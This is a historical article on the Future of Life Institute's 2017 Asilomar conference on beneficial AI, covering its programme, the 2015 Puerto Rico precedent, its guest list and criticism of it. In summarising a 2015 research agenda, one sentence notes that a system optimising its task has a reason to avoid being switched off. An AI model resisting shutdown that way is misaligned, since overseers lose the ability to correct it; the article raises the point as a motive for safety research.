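# The Beneficial AI 2017 conference at Asilomar: attendees, programme and format

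## The 2015 Puerto Rico meeting and the plan for a second one

Beneficial AI 2017 was a conference on the future of artificial intelligence (AI), held from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, organised it and brought together roughly 160 AI researchers, company leaders, economists, lawyers and philosophers. FLI also ran a two-day workshop beforehand for researchers who held its grants. The conference is best known for producing the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 statements on AI research, ethics and long-term issues. Conn (2017) calls the conference a sequel in *Beneficial AI 2017*, FLI's page on the event. FLI had held its first AI conference in Puerto Rico two years earlier, and it reused almost the same timetable at Asilomar.

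### FLI and its subject

Five people founded FLI in March 2014, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. They wanted to reduce existential risks, dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. At the time of the Puerto Rico meeting, FLI was less than a year old and still "volunteer-run", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015). In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015), FLI's president, listed some of the questions it was taking to AI researchers, economists and lawyers, including what happens to people if machines gradually replace them at work, and when, if ever, machines will outcompete humans at all intellectual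 tasks.

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Some people expect AI to move quickly from the first to the second through an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, which then do the same. AI safety research is work on making AI systems do what people intend, and it covers both today's systems and far more capable ones.

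In 2015 much of this was still awkward for a working AI researcher. Only six years earlier, a panel of 25 prominent researchers had been sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control, according to its co-chairs' report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). The president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the leading scientific society in AI, had commissioned the panel in 2008 to study the long-term future of AI, including the worry that people might lose control of it. One subgroup suggested outreach to explain how unlikely the radical outcomes were, and wanted attention to return to shorter-term problems. But the panel's members also thought it worth studying how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

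Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, discussed the 2009 panel in a talk at Puerto Rico. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings in 2009 had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. He attributed the change mainly to machine perception, which had finally started to work. Researchers had spent decades building methods for reasoning and planning that relied on some other system to supply visual and audio input, and they could now connect the two. He also pointed out that the core ideas behind deep learning, the method responsible for much of this progress, dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data, and that the field had not expected their success.

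So the mood had shifted, but researchers who took up the subject still risked sensational press coverage and accusations of disloyalty from within the profession. A newspaper could report a research donation as a move against a "robot uprising". In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) mention that people had called their agenda "anti-AI", a label they strongly reject.

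### San Juan, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" in San Juan. *AI conference* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) describes it as the organisation's first conference. Guests arrived by the evening of Friday 2 January 2015 and left after lunch on Monday 5 January. About 80 people attended, according to *2015*, FLI's review of its year (Conn, 2015). FLI admitted no journalists and promised not to publish anyone's remarks without permission.

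Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the meeting's aim as finding promising research directions that could help people get the most out of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. This modest aim didn't require anyone to agree that superintelligence was coming or that it would be dangerous.

The programme had five three-hour blocks. The first had one review talk on each of the conference's four themes: Ryan Calo, a law scholar, on AI and the law; Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), on the economy; Richard Sutton, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, on how and when human-level AI might come; and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, on the long-term future. The other four blocks covered one theme each. A typical one opened with a few 20-minute talks, followed by a panel. Panel members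 who had not yet spoken made short opening remarks before the general discussion.

The organisers carefully separated the subjects of two of those blocks. The Sunday morning session covered whether human-level AI would happen, when, and by what technical route. In the programme, the organisers told speakers to leave questions about what would follow, whether machines would have goals, and ethics until four in the afternoon. The afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", took those up, with talks by Selman, Tallinn, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. This let researchers argue about timing without first taking a position on catastrophe. It also confined the most contentious topic to one block, 3 hours out of 15, though Russell's overview talk had touched on it too. The last morning covered law and ethics. The programme gave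 the example that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual deaths on American roads, their makers would receive 16,000 lawsuits and no thank-you notes.

On both full days, the timetable included two and a quarter hours of "free play/breakout sessions on the beach" between the morning and afternoon blocks. After coffee, the small discussion groups had fifteen minutes to report back.

### What came out of it

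Two documents and a large sum of money followed the meeting. The first document was an open letter arguing that research on making AI robust and beneficial was important and timely, and that researchers could start on it at once. According to Conn's review, few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and by the end essentially everyone there had signed. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and the count later passed 8,000.

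The second document was the research priorities paper by Russell and colleagues, drafted with the attendees' input, which the letter endorsed. Conn calls it the key product of the conference. It covers economics, law and ethics at some length, but its treatment of computer science shows best how it made the subject respectable. It divides the ways in which a system can go wrong into four engineering problems:

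- *verification*, or proving that a system has the formal properties its designers wanted;
- *validity*, or making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements doesn't behave badly anyway;
- *security* against deliberate manipulation;
- *control*, or keeping the ability to correct a system once it is running.

The example for validity is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will keep dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. The designer wanted a clean floor but told the robot to maximize the dirt it collected. This kind of failure doesn't require superintelligence. The paper then goes through the same four headings again for very capable systems, where a validity failure does more harm and new difficulties appear. For example, a system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid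 being switched off.

Estimates of the chance of success in building such systems varied widely, so Russell and colleagues had to justify spending anything on the second, long-term list. They compared the spending to home insurance, which people buy without believing that their house will probably burn down. A modest research budget was likewise justified, they argued, as long as the probability of success wasn't negligible. To answer anyone confident that it was negligible, they cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

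All of this made the letter easy to sign, even for someone who thought superintelligence was a fantasy but wanted safer cars and better software verification. The near-unanimity at San Juan is therefore good evidence only that the guests thought the research was worthwhile. Selman wrote in his slides from the same weekend that AI researchers had reached no consensus on what to do about human-level AI.

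On 15 January 2015 FLI announced that Musk would give it $10 million for a worldwide research programme. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, reproduced Musk's explanation that leading AI researchers were saying safety was important and he agreed with them. On that account the letter prompted the gift, though it can't have been the only cause, since Musk was already an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge with concerns close to FLI's. CSER (2015) added that most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

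FLI invited proposals and received nearly 300. On 1 July 2015 it announced 37 winning teams, about one applicant in eight, who would share about $7 million over up to three years (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). FLI had planned to spend $6 million of Musk's gift in this round. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, thought too many good proposals would miss out and added $1,186,000, bringing the total to $7,186,000, or roughly $194,000 per team. FLI kept the other $4 million of Musk's money for whichever areas turned out most promising. The Open Philanthropy contribution is why Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* gives a total larger than Musk's $10 million gift.

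Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) calls the programme the first formal call for proposals in the field and praises the selection, but also describes problems with the round. Musk had required FLI to pay out his money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, which made one-year and two-year projects hard to fit in until the extra money arrived. FLI had told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance. Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets and long forms had deterred some strong proposals from leading institutions, and that this was partly why few of the winning projects focused on deep learning. That gap was odd, since deep learning had done much to change researchers' views.

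Early verdicts on the conference were warm, and mostly came from people with a stake in it. Open Philanthropy wrote that FLI had organised it quickly and that it had led to "a decisive result". Nate Soares directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the long-term problem and won one of the grants. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), he predicted that some would come to see Puerto Rico as the birthplace of the field of AI alignment, another name for much of AI safety research. Soares also had outside evidence, since AAAI had just hosted its first workshop on safety and ethics and two big machine learning conferences were about to hold sessions on AI safety. But the AAAI workshop took place in the same month as Puerto Rico, so its organisers must have planned it before the guests met in San Juan. Interest in AI safety was already growing, and the conference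 sped up that growth and brought it funding. It also started collaborations. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, told a Carnegie Council audience (2018) that the project under discussion had begun at Puerto Rico, which all four panellists had attended.

### A harder aim for 2017

Unlike the first conference, FLI's second was meant "to discern the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist" (Future of Life Institute, *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar*, 2017).

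An attempt to agree on a shared vision could fail in a way that a list of research directions could not. An economist could add labour-market forecasting to the list, and a logician could add self-modifying programs, without either giving anything up. A shared vision consists of statements about what ought to happen, which people can reject. For example, one of the eventual principles advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI capabilities. Someone who had signed the 2015 letter for the sake of safer cars, and who felt sure that machines would never get far beyond that, now had to decide whether to give up that belief.

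How much doubt FLI felt beforehand is unclear. The page with that sentence is dated 18 January 2017, but it also describes the principles as having since become among the most influential of their kind, so at least part of the text was written later. FLI certainly planned to seek agreement. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), published a few weeks after the meeting, describes the breakout groups discussing "what basic principles we could all agree on", and FLI had surveyed the guests on a draft list before they arrived.

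### The two timetables

Although the two meetings had different purposes, FLI kept almost the same format. The table shows both programmes. A plenary session is one that everyone attends together.

| | Puerto Rico, 2015 | Asilomar, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Nothing | Workshop for grant holders, 4–5 January: 13 hours of talks and panels, 3 hours of breakouts |
| Day 1, morning | Saturday 3 January, 9:00–12:00: overview | Friday 6 January, 9:00–12:00: overview, as progress since 2015 |
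| Day 1, after lunch | 13:00–15:15: breakouts on the beach; 15:45–16:00: reports | 13:00–15:00: breakouts |
| Day 1, late afternoon | 16:00–19:00: economics | 15:00–18:00: economics |
| Day 2, morning | 9:00–12:00: human-level AI | 9:00–12:00: human-level AI |
| Day 2, after lunch | 13:00–15:15: breakouts on the beach; 15:45–16:00: reports | 13:00–15:00: breakouts |
| Day 2, late afternoon | 16:00–19:00: intelligence explosion | 15:00–18:00: superintelligence |
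| Day 3, morning | 9:00–12:00: law and ethics | 9:00–12:00: law, policy and ethics |
| Plenary hours | 5 × 3 = 15 | 5 × 3 = 15 (28 with the workshop) |
| Breakout hours | 2 × 2¼ = 4½ | 2 × 2 = 4 (7 with the workshop) |
| Panels in the main conference | 4 | 8 |

The two meetings took their subjects in the same order and had the same number of plenary hours. The biggest addition in 2017 was the workshop, held because the Puerto Rico meeting had led to grants and the grant holders now had work to report. A grant holder who attended everything in 2017 had 35 hours of programme, compared with 19½ in 2015, not counting the short reports from the beach.

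Within the three-hour blocks, the emphasis moved from lectures to discussion. The number of panels doubled, with three on the last morning. The 2017 programme lists 49 panel seats and the 2015 programme lists 15, but in San Juan each session's speakers seem to have joined its panel as well. If all 13 of them did, the 2015 total rises to 28 and the average panel had seven members, slightly more than at Asilomar. The largest panel was still in 2017, when nine people discussed what would follow from human-level AI. The extra seats let FLI put more of a longer guest list on stage but left each person less time.

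The new aim should show in the breakout groups, but surprisingly they had less time in 2017. In 2015 they had four and a half hours and did not have to produce anything specific. In 2017 they had to comment on a common text, and the main conference gave them four hours. Its timetable also has no slot for reporting back. This was workable only because FLI had done so much of the drafting and surveying in advance.

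### Committees and sponsors

The scientific organising committee for the Puerto Rico meeting had eleven members: Brynjolfsson, Russell, Selman and Tegmark; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel with Selman; Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google; Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at Padua; Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London; and Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the three founders of DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. The committee for Asilomar had the same members except for Shanahan and the three DeepMind founders, leaving seven.

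Conn's page gives no reason for the change, but a quarrel seems unlikely, since all three founders spoke at Asilomar. In 2015 four of the eleven organisers worked for Google or its subsidiary. In 2017 only one of the seven did, alongside one from Microsoft and Rossi, who had since taken a post at IBM. The smaller committee was better balanced for a meeting intended to represent the whole AI community. All its members had liked the first format enough to use it again, which may be why it survived. Six of the seven local organisers from 2015 were also among the nine in 2017.

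The 2017 conference had more sponsors than the Puerto Rico meeting. Tallinn paid for the earlier meeting, according to CSER, which helped organise it, and the Future of Life Institute also lists itself among the supporters. The 2017 sponsors were Tallinn; Musk; the Open Philanthropy Project; the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines, an academic research centre; and Alexander Tamas, whose name was already on an Oxford fellowship in machine superintelligence. The first three had paid for either the earlier conference or the grants. Musk and Tallinn were also among the many speakers in the most disputed session, on superintelligence, at both conferences.

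### What the name Asilomar evoked

Scientists who heard in 2017 that a group was meeting at Asilomar to agree on principles would have thought of the 1975 meeting there on recombinant DNA. In the early 1970s biologists had learned to join genes from different species in one molecule. Some feared that bacteria carrying tumour-virus genes might infect laboratory workers or escape. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that in July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking for a voluntary halt to two kinds of experiment: putting resistance genes into bacteria that lacked them, and linking animal-virus genes to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria carry. Everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

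About 150 scientists met for four days in February 1975 to decide whether to lift that moratorium. Lawyers attended to advise them, and 16 journalists to report on the conference. The scientists concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976. The guidelines matched each type of experiment with a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and showers on exit, and a level of biological containment. The stricter biological levels required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

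AI researchers had already met at Asilomar once, when the AAAI panel held its only face-to-face meeting there on 21 and 22 February 2009. Horvitz and Selman wrote that they chose it mainly as "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", and also for its association with scientists taking responsibility for their work. Both later sat on FLI's committee. Seven of the 19 people in the AAAI group photograph returned to Asilomar in 2017.

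In the same report, Horvitz and Selman warned against taking the parallel further. They wrote that the biologists had faced an urgent decision in a fast-moving field, during a moratorium, whereas AI had made graceful progress that its own practitioners found a little disappointing. That reason was weaker by January 2015, when Selman himself told the San Juan audience that progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. By then he had two better reasons. The 1975 experiments carried immediate risks to researchers and the public, and physical containment and a ban on certain experiments did much to reduce those risks. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but restricting the underlying technology would be much harder, because face recognition already existed and self-driving cars needed autonomous control. He hoped instead for agreement on safeguards inside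 the systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate programs to monitor them.

The two fields also differed in who could enforce guidelines. The NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA research and could withhold money from a laboratory that ignored the guidelines. FLI had about $7 million out in grants, but Google, Facebook and Baidu did not need that money to continue their AI work. By then they were putting commercial effort into AI on a scale that Selman called unprecedented in the field.

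## Choosing whom to invite

FLI kept the Puerto Rico timetable for Asilomar but roughly doubled the guest list. It invited many more people from AI companies and university laboratories, and added some with no professional connection to AI. Nobody could attend without an invitation, so the organisers in effect decided who counted as the "AI community" whose shared vision they hoped to find.

### How many people came

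The best evidence for the guest list is the caption to the group photograph on Conn's page. It lists 156 names, with 82 in the standing row, 58 in the sitting row and 16 under "not in photo", and marks one more person with only a question mark. The programme adds two speakers missing from the caption, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Rao Kambhampati, then president of AAAI. Both have entries in the booklet of biographies that accompanies Conn's page. That makes 158 named people, or 159 including the unnamed one.

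The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) gives a lower figure, 146 attendees at the main conference. Part of the difference must be people who came only for the grant holders' workshop. But 146 still looks slightly low. The photograph, which FLI scheduled for the first morning of the main conference, shows 141 people. Nine of the main conference's speakers are not in it, which brings the total to at least 150. Perhaps FLI did not count some of its own staff.

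*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), the most detailed published criticism of the meeting, puts attendance at over 1,000, about six times the actual figure. Blue and Hogan may have confused guests with signatories, since 1,273 AI researchers had signed the principles, according to FLI's annual report.

The Future of Life Institute's caption for the group photograph from the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting lists 79 people, 47 of whom came again in 2017. The true 2015 total was a little higher, because the institute's booklet of biographies for that meeting, *The Future of AI* (2015), includes at least four people who aren't in the photograph. One of them, Nick Hay, also came to Asilomar. So about six in ten of the Puerto Rico group returned, and they made up three in ten of the Asilomar group.

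The 110 or so newcomers made up for the shortage of deep learning researchers that Open Philanthropy had noticed in FLI's grants. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of deep learning, came in 2017. Ian Goodfellow also came. He had invented generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce convincing fakes and another learns to spot them. Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine, who were using deep learning to train robots, were also on the list. None of the five is in the 2015 caption. Anyone hoping to speak for AI researchers in 2017 needed people like these, because deep learning dominated the field by then.

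### Who they were

The table sorts all 158 by their main job at the time. The numbers are approximate because some people could go in more than one row. The top row, for example, includes LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook but was also a professor at New York University (NYU), and Viktoriya Krakovna, who worked at DeepMind but had co-founded FLI.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
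| Companies and private AI laboratories | 39 | Hassabis (DeepMind), LeCun (Facebook), Andrew Ng (Baidu), Tom Gruber (Apple), Dario Amodei (OpenAI) |
| University AI researchers | 37 | Bengio (Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Manuela Veloso (Carnegie Mellon), Moshe Vardi (Rice) |
| AI safety and existential-risk groups, including FLI | 28 | Nick Bostrom (Future of Humanity Institute), Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky (MIRI), Jaan Tallinn (CSER) |
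| Lawyers, rights groups and arms-control campaigners | 8 | Ryan Calo (University of Washington), Anthony Romero (American Civil Liberties Union), Steve Goose (Human Rights Watch) |
| Philosophers and ethicists | 7 | David Chalmers (NYU), Patrick Lin (California Polytechnic State University), Wendell Wallach (Yale) |
| Funders and foundations | 7 | Holden Karnofsky (Open Philanthropy), Alexander Tamas, Nicolas Berggruen |
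| Economists and other social scientists | 6 | Erik Brynjolfsson (MIT), Jeffrey Sachs (Columbia), Daniel Kahneman (Princeton) |
| Governments and the United Nations | 3 | Jason Matheny (IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies), Irakli Beridze (UN crime and justice research institute), Angela Kane (formerly UN disarmament chief) |
| Others | 23 | Vitalik Buterin (Ethereum), Joseph Gordon-Levitt (actor), Martin Rees (astronomer), Sam Harris (author) |

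About two-thirds of the guests worked on AI or on its risks. There were few economists for a conference that devoted one of its five main blocks to economics. Kahneman was a psychologist, although he had a Nobel prize in economics. Two of the three people in the government row were still in office, and the third, Kane, had left her UN post in 2015.

The last row lists the most unusual guests. Buterin had co-founded Ethereum, a network for running programs and currencies on a shared ledger. Gordon-Levitt was developing a short animated series about whether a machine could beat a human at electoral politics. ShaoLan Hsueh had created a popular method for learning Chinese. A few people on the list were there as somebody's spouse, son or assistant, so not everyone listed was chosen as an expert.

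Google and its subsidiary DeepMind employed about half the guests in the top row. They also employed eight of the 51 speakers listed in the programme for the main conference: Peter Norvig, Eric Schmidt, Ray Kurzweil and Kent Walker from Google, and Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman and Krakovna from DeepMind. Google's co-founder Larry Page attended too, but is not listed as a speaker. OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory barely a year old, had about seven people there besides Elon Musk, who had co-founded it with Sam Altman.

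Google's prominence among the speakers is hard to fault on grounds of expertise, because much of the most advanced work was happening there. It was more awkward because the meeting would also write principles on how developers ought to behave. If those principles bound anyone, they would bind some of the guests with the most to say about them.

Three of the meeting's five sponsors, Musk, Tallinn and Tamas, also attended in person. The other two, Open Philanthropy and the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines, were represented by their heads, Karnofsky and Tomaso Poggio. Three of the Oxford researchers, Stuart Armstrong, Eric Drexler and Owain Evans, held posts named after Tamas, and dozens of other guests had FLI grants that Musk and Open Philanthropy had funded. These guests had some reason to go along with their hosts' view that AI safety mattered. There is no evidence that any of them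 held back, but FLI could have counted their support as less independent than LeCun's or Ng's.

### The case for a mixed list

Scott Alexander, a blogger, tried to decline his invitation because he had never programmed anything beyond a beginner's exercise. He recalls in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* that the organisers told him they wanted people from diverse fields to discuss everything from technological unemployment to drones to superintelligence. He shared a car from San Francisco airport with guests as varied as two computer science professors, the inventor of Ethereum and a UN chemical weapons inspector.

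Alexander thought the mixture also had a tactical use. A computer scientist wary of the topic of superintelligence could tell colleagues that the trip was about autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and jobs, and also hear Musk talk about superintelligence while there. The scientist would see eminent people applauded for calling for an end to the taboo on safety research. One of the best-received talks was about a postdoc who had hidden his interest in the subject from his professor, and later learned that the professor had been hiding the same interest from everyone else.

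If many researchers are privately interested in AI safety but each thinks the others would disapprove, a famous guest who openly supports it does more good than another paper on the subject. This is a strong reason to invite celebrated people, and winning this kind of acceptance seems to have been a large part of FLI's aim. In FLI's annual report, Tegmark called Asilomar a milestone in "mainstreaming AGI safety" and stressed how eminent the signatories were.

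But the same mechanism can also make people appear to agree when they don't. Alexander wrote that the conference created common knowledge that everyone valued alignment research, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". He meant this partly as a joke and admired the result. Still, creating the appearance of a shared vision is a concern for a meeting held to discover whether one exists.

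FLI invited people likely to disagree. Alexander noticed many researchers who were publicly sceptical of superintelligence. One guest, the University of Washington computer scientist Dan Weld, agreed as a scientist with the principle against strong assumptions about the limits of AI, but it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and about a terrorist deliberately programming an AI system to kill. FLI published his objection on its page about the principles.

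Other guests valued the mixture for what they learned from it. In Conn's *Anca Dragan Interview* (2017), Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, said a big highlight was having people from industry and academia together, with computer scientists alongside economists, lawyers and philosophers. She also argued that plenty of AI researchers should take part in such discussions. Without them, she thought, the discussion would be left to well-intentioned people who didn't know how the technology worked and might get their idea of the risks from science fiction.

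Lin, the philosopher in the table, said in Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017) that he already knew most of the arguments and was most impressed by the people. His favourite speakers included Sachs and Romero, who had not usually taken part in discussions of AI. He defended Gordon-Levitt's presence by contrasting hard power, such as sending in troops or money, with soft power, which works by persuasion. Lin thought Hollywood was perhaps America's greatest source of soft power, and that films such as *Ex Machina* and *Her* shaped how people thought about AI.

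Soft power explains why a film-maker might be useful to FLI after the conference, but it's a weaker reason for giving him a say in the wording of a principle.

FLI was looking for the AI community's shared vision, but Lin told Conn that no such community existed, only a "Frankenstein-stitching together of various communities" of programmers, engineers, roboticists and data scientists. AI developers have none of the required training, licences or professional codes that doctors and architects have. He argued that AI needs people from many fields, which also makes it hard to form them into one culture. If he was right, FLI had no natural membership list to sample from, and a different organiser could have invited a quite different "community" and perhaps found a different vision.

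Both interviews come from FLI's website, and both guests had signed the principles, so their praise isn't neutral. It also shows only that guests enjoyed meeting one another. Lin did mention one concrete result, which was that within three months he was starting to work with people he had met there.

### Who was missing

Alexander described the guests as mostly Americans and Europeans, some with good connections in their own governments. They discussed arms races, in which two teams are close to building superintelligence and each has a reason to skip safety tests because the winner gains a huge advantage. Preventing this between countries takes international cooperation, but the guests realised that they had no comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers. Alexander asked his blog's readers to put him in touch with some.

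The programme supports his point. Baidu is the only employer listed in it with headquarters in Asia, and none is based in Africa or Latin America. The caption also names Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo. One of the eventual principles says that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but most of the Chinese teams that would have to be persuaded to follow it had no part in writing it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, seems to have wanted broader participation too. In a statement from CSER (2017), he praised the meeting and looked forward to "more partners from around the world" joining.

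Even fewer invitees were ordinary people affected by AI. The two panels on work and the economy included computer scientists, economists and executives from Google, DeepMind, Baidu and LinkedIn, but nobody from a trade union. According to FLI's annual report, a key goal of the conference was to produce principles that "AI researchers, social scientists, industry leaders, and laypeople could agree on". FLI invited a number of people from each of the first three groups, but the closest to laypeople were an actor, a blogger and some entrepreneurs.

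Blue and Hogan make the broadest complaint. They object that a small, economically privileged and predominantly white group claimed to speak for the benefit of all humanity, and that the public could read the results but had no influence on the agenda. They add that current uses of AI harm already disadvantaged people most, and that leading critics of those uses, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, Safiya Noble and Meredith Whittaker, were conspicuously absent.

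They are wrong about Whittaker, who then worked at Google and is in the seated row of the photograph. Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who researched discrimination in data and the accountability of algorithms, spoke on the panel about law. The main objection still stands despite these corrections, because this kind of criticism had little presence at Asilomar. The programme lists no slot for Whittaker and only one for Crawford, on a panel of five.

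Blue and Hogan also think industry was too dominant, and they quote a warning from Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 Asilomar meeting. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists from publicly funded institutions should agree with the public on how to regulate a new technology as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominate the research "it will simply be too late". By the count above, companies and private laboratories supplied a quarter of the 2017 guests, about as many as university AI research did, so they did not dominate the guest list. But companies were already very strong in the research itself, which was the subject of Berg's warning.

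Some of these problems were foreseeable. In 2000 the lawyer and ethicist Alexander Capron organised a meeting to ask whether the 1975 model still worked. According to Blue and Hogan, those present, including many of the original organisers, concluded that it didn't. Opinion on biotechnology had polarised, commercial interests had made self-government by scientists less credible, and future meetings needed a broader range of values and expertise. Capron told Michigan Public (2025) that worries about danger had prompted the 1975 meeting, but that most of the scientists there were more taken with the research they would soon be doing. Stilgoe writes in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation* that the people who set the 1975 agenda were the ones the resulting rules would govern.

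FLI followed part of Capron's advice. It included economists, lawyers, philosophers and rights campaigners on the 2017 programme, but didn't give outsiders a share in deciding what to discuss.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has defended closed meetings in general terms. Its *Asilomar AI Principles* describes FLI's invitation-only conferences as a way to improve coordination, and says FLI believes that meetings of experts from industry, academia and around the world can improve "our collective future". After the conference, FLI opened the principles to signatures and ran a series of articles inviting readers to discuss them one at a time, but the list was already finished. The press mentions in FLI's annual report also included a *Guardian* article whose headline called for messy democratic discussions about the future.

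How much this matters depends on what the principles were for. A closed meeting is a reasonable way to learn what AI experts and people in neighbouring fields can agree on, and a smaller group can talk more freely, but it can't establish what everyone else wants. The last of the 23 principles is that superintelligence should serve "widely shared ethical ideals", and Lin pointed out to Conn that the hard part would be working out what those are. A guest list drawn mostly from American and European professionals was poorly suited to that task.

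### How later meetings chose

The first clear attempt to include a wider range of people came nine months later, at a meeting on 12 October 2017. The University of Tokyo's *Beneficial AI Tokyo* explains that most initiatives for safe and beneficial AI were Western, mainly from English-speaking countries, and needed perspectives from elsewhere. The university's AI centre organised the meeting with Araya, a Japanese company, and two Cambridge research centres. Speakers came from Rakuten, Microsoft Japan, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence and Peking University. The topics included who gets a say in AI ethics and how AI could help the world's poorest billion people.

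At least eight people on the Asilomar list spoke at the Tokyo meeting or helped organise or advise it, among them Tallinn, Krakovna, Matsuo and the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price. The meeting therefore looks more like an extension of the same network into Japan than a rival to it. The range of countries grew, but the speakers were still academics, company representatives and people from research organisations.

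FLI changed the subject from AI to AGI for its next conference, Beneficial AGI, held in Puerto Rico in January 2019. Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI* (2019) lists Daniela Amodei, then a manager at OpenAI, among the participants.

A much larger meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 also experimented with its invitations. "The Spirit of Asilomar" marked 50 years since the recombinant DNA meeting and had no direct link to FLI's conference, although it also covered AI. According to Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy brought together 300 people from six continents for four days. Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* describes a broader group than in 1975 and an event that included art and culture. The organisers also invited 50 younger people as "Next Generation Leaders".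 One of them, writing for NC State University, saw the diversity of the guests as a response to the criticism that scientists had dominated the original meeting.

Another of the 50 was less impressed. Writing on GMWatch, a site that campaigns against genetic engineering in food, she acknowledged that the guests included social scientists, artists, journalists and people from non-governmental organisations, but found that most of them effectively worked in biotechnology. Although she was a critic writing for a campaign site, her observation also fits the Asilomar AI list, where guests came from many disciplines and two-thirds worked on AI or its risks. It is fairly easy to invite people from more countries and university departments, but it takes more deliberate effort to find people whose living doesn't depend on the technology and give them enough places to affect the result.

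### What became of the guests

Several of the guests went on to run leading AI companies, and some of them fell out. In November 2023 OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman. Three of the four directors who voted him out, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had been at Asilomar with him. Amodei had by then left OpenAI and co-founded a rival, Anthropic. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). All four had sat on panels at Asilomar over the same weekend in 2017.

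## The workshop for grant holders

The researchers FLI had funded after the Puerto Rico conference arrived at Asilomar early. They signed up for discussion groups at a reception on Tuesday 3 January, and over the next two days they described their funded work to one another. The other guests arrived on Thursday, in time for a second reception that evening.

The programme on Conn's page groups the talks by problem. It lists five on value learning, six on verification, safe self-modification and complexity, seven on control and uncertainty, and five on governance and ethics, the subject of Sunday morning's session. A few more on education and prediction came at the end. After each of the three technical groups, the speakers formed a panel on where their area should go next. A second panel then discussed a broader question, such as whether anyone would ever build human-level AI.

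Seven people shared an hour of lightning talks after lunch on Wednesday. The timetable also had three one-hour breakout sessions. For brainstorming at the meeting, the Future of Life Institute supplied *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), its survey of possible research topics ranging from logical uncertainty to infinite ethics.

The pace was fast, with seven speakers and two panels in three hours on Thursday morning. Even with half-hour panels and no coffee break, each speaker would have had about 17 minutes to cover more than a year of work.

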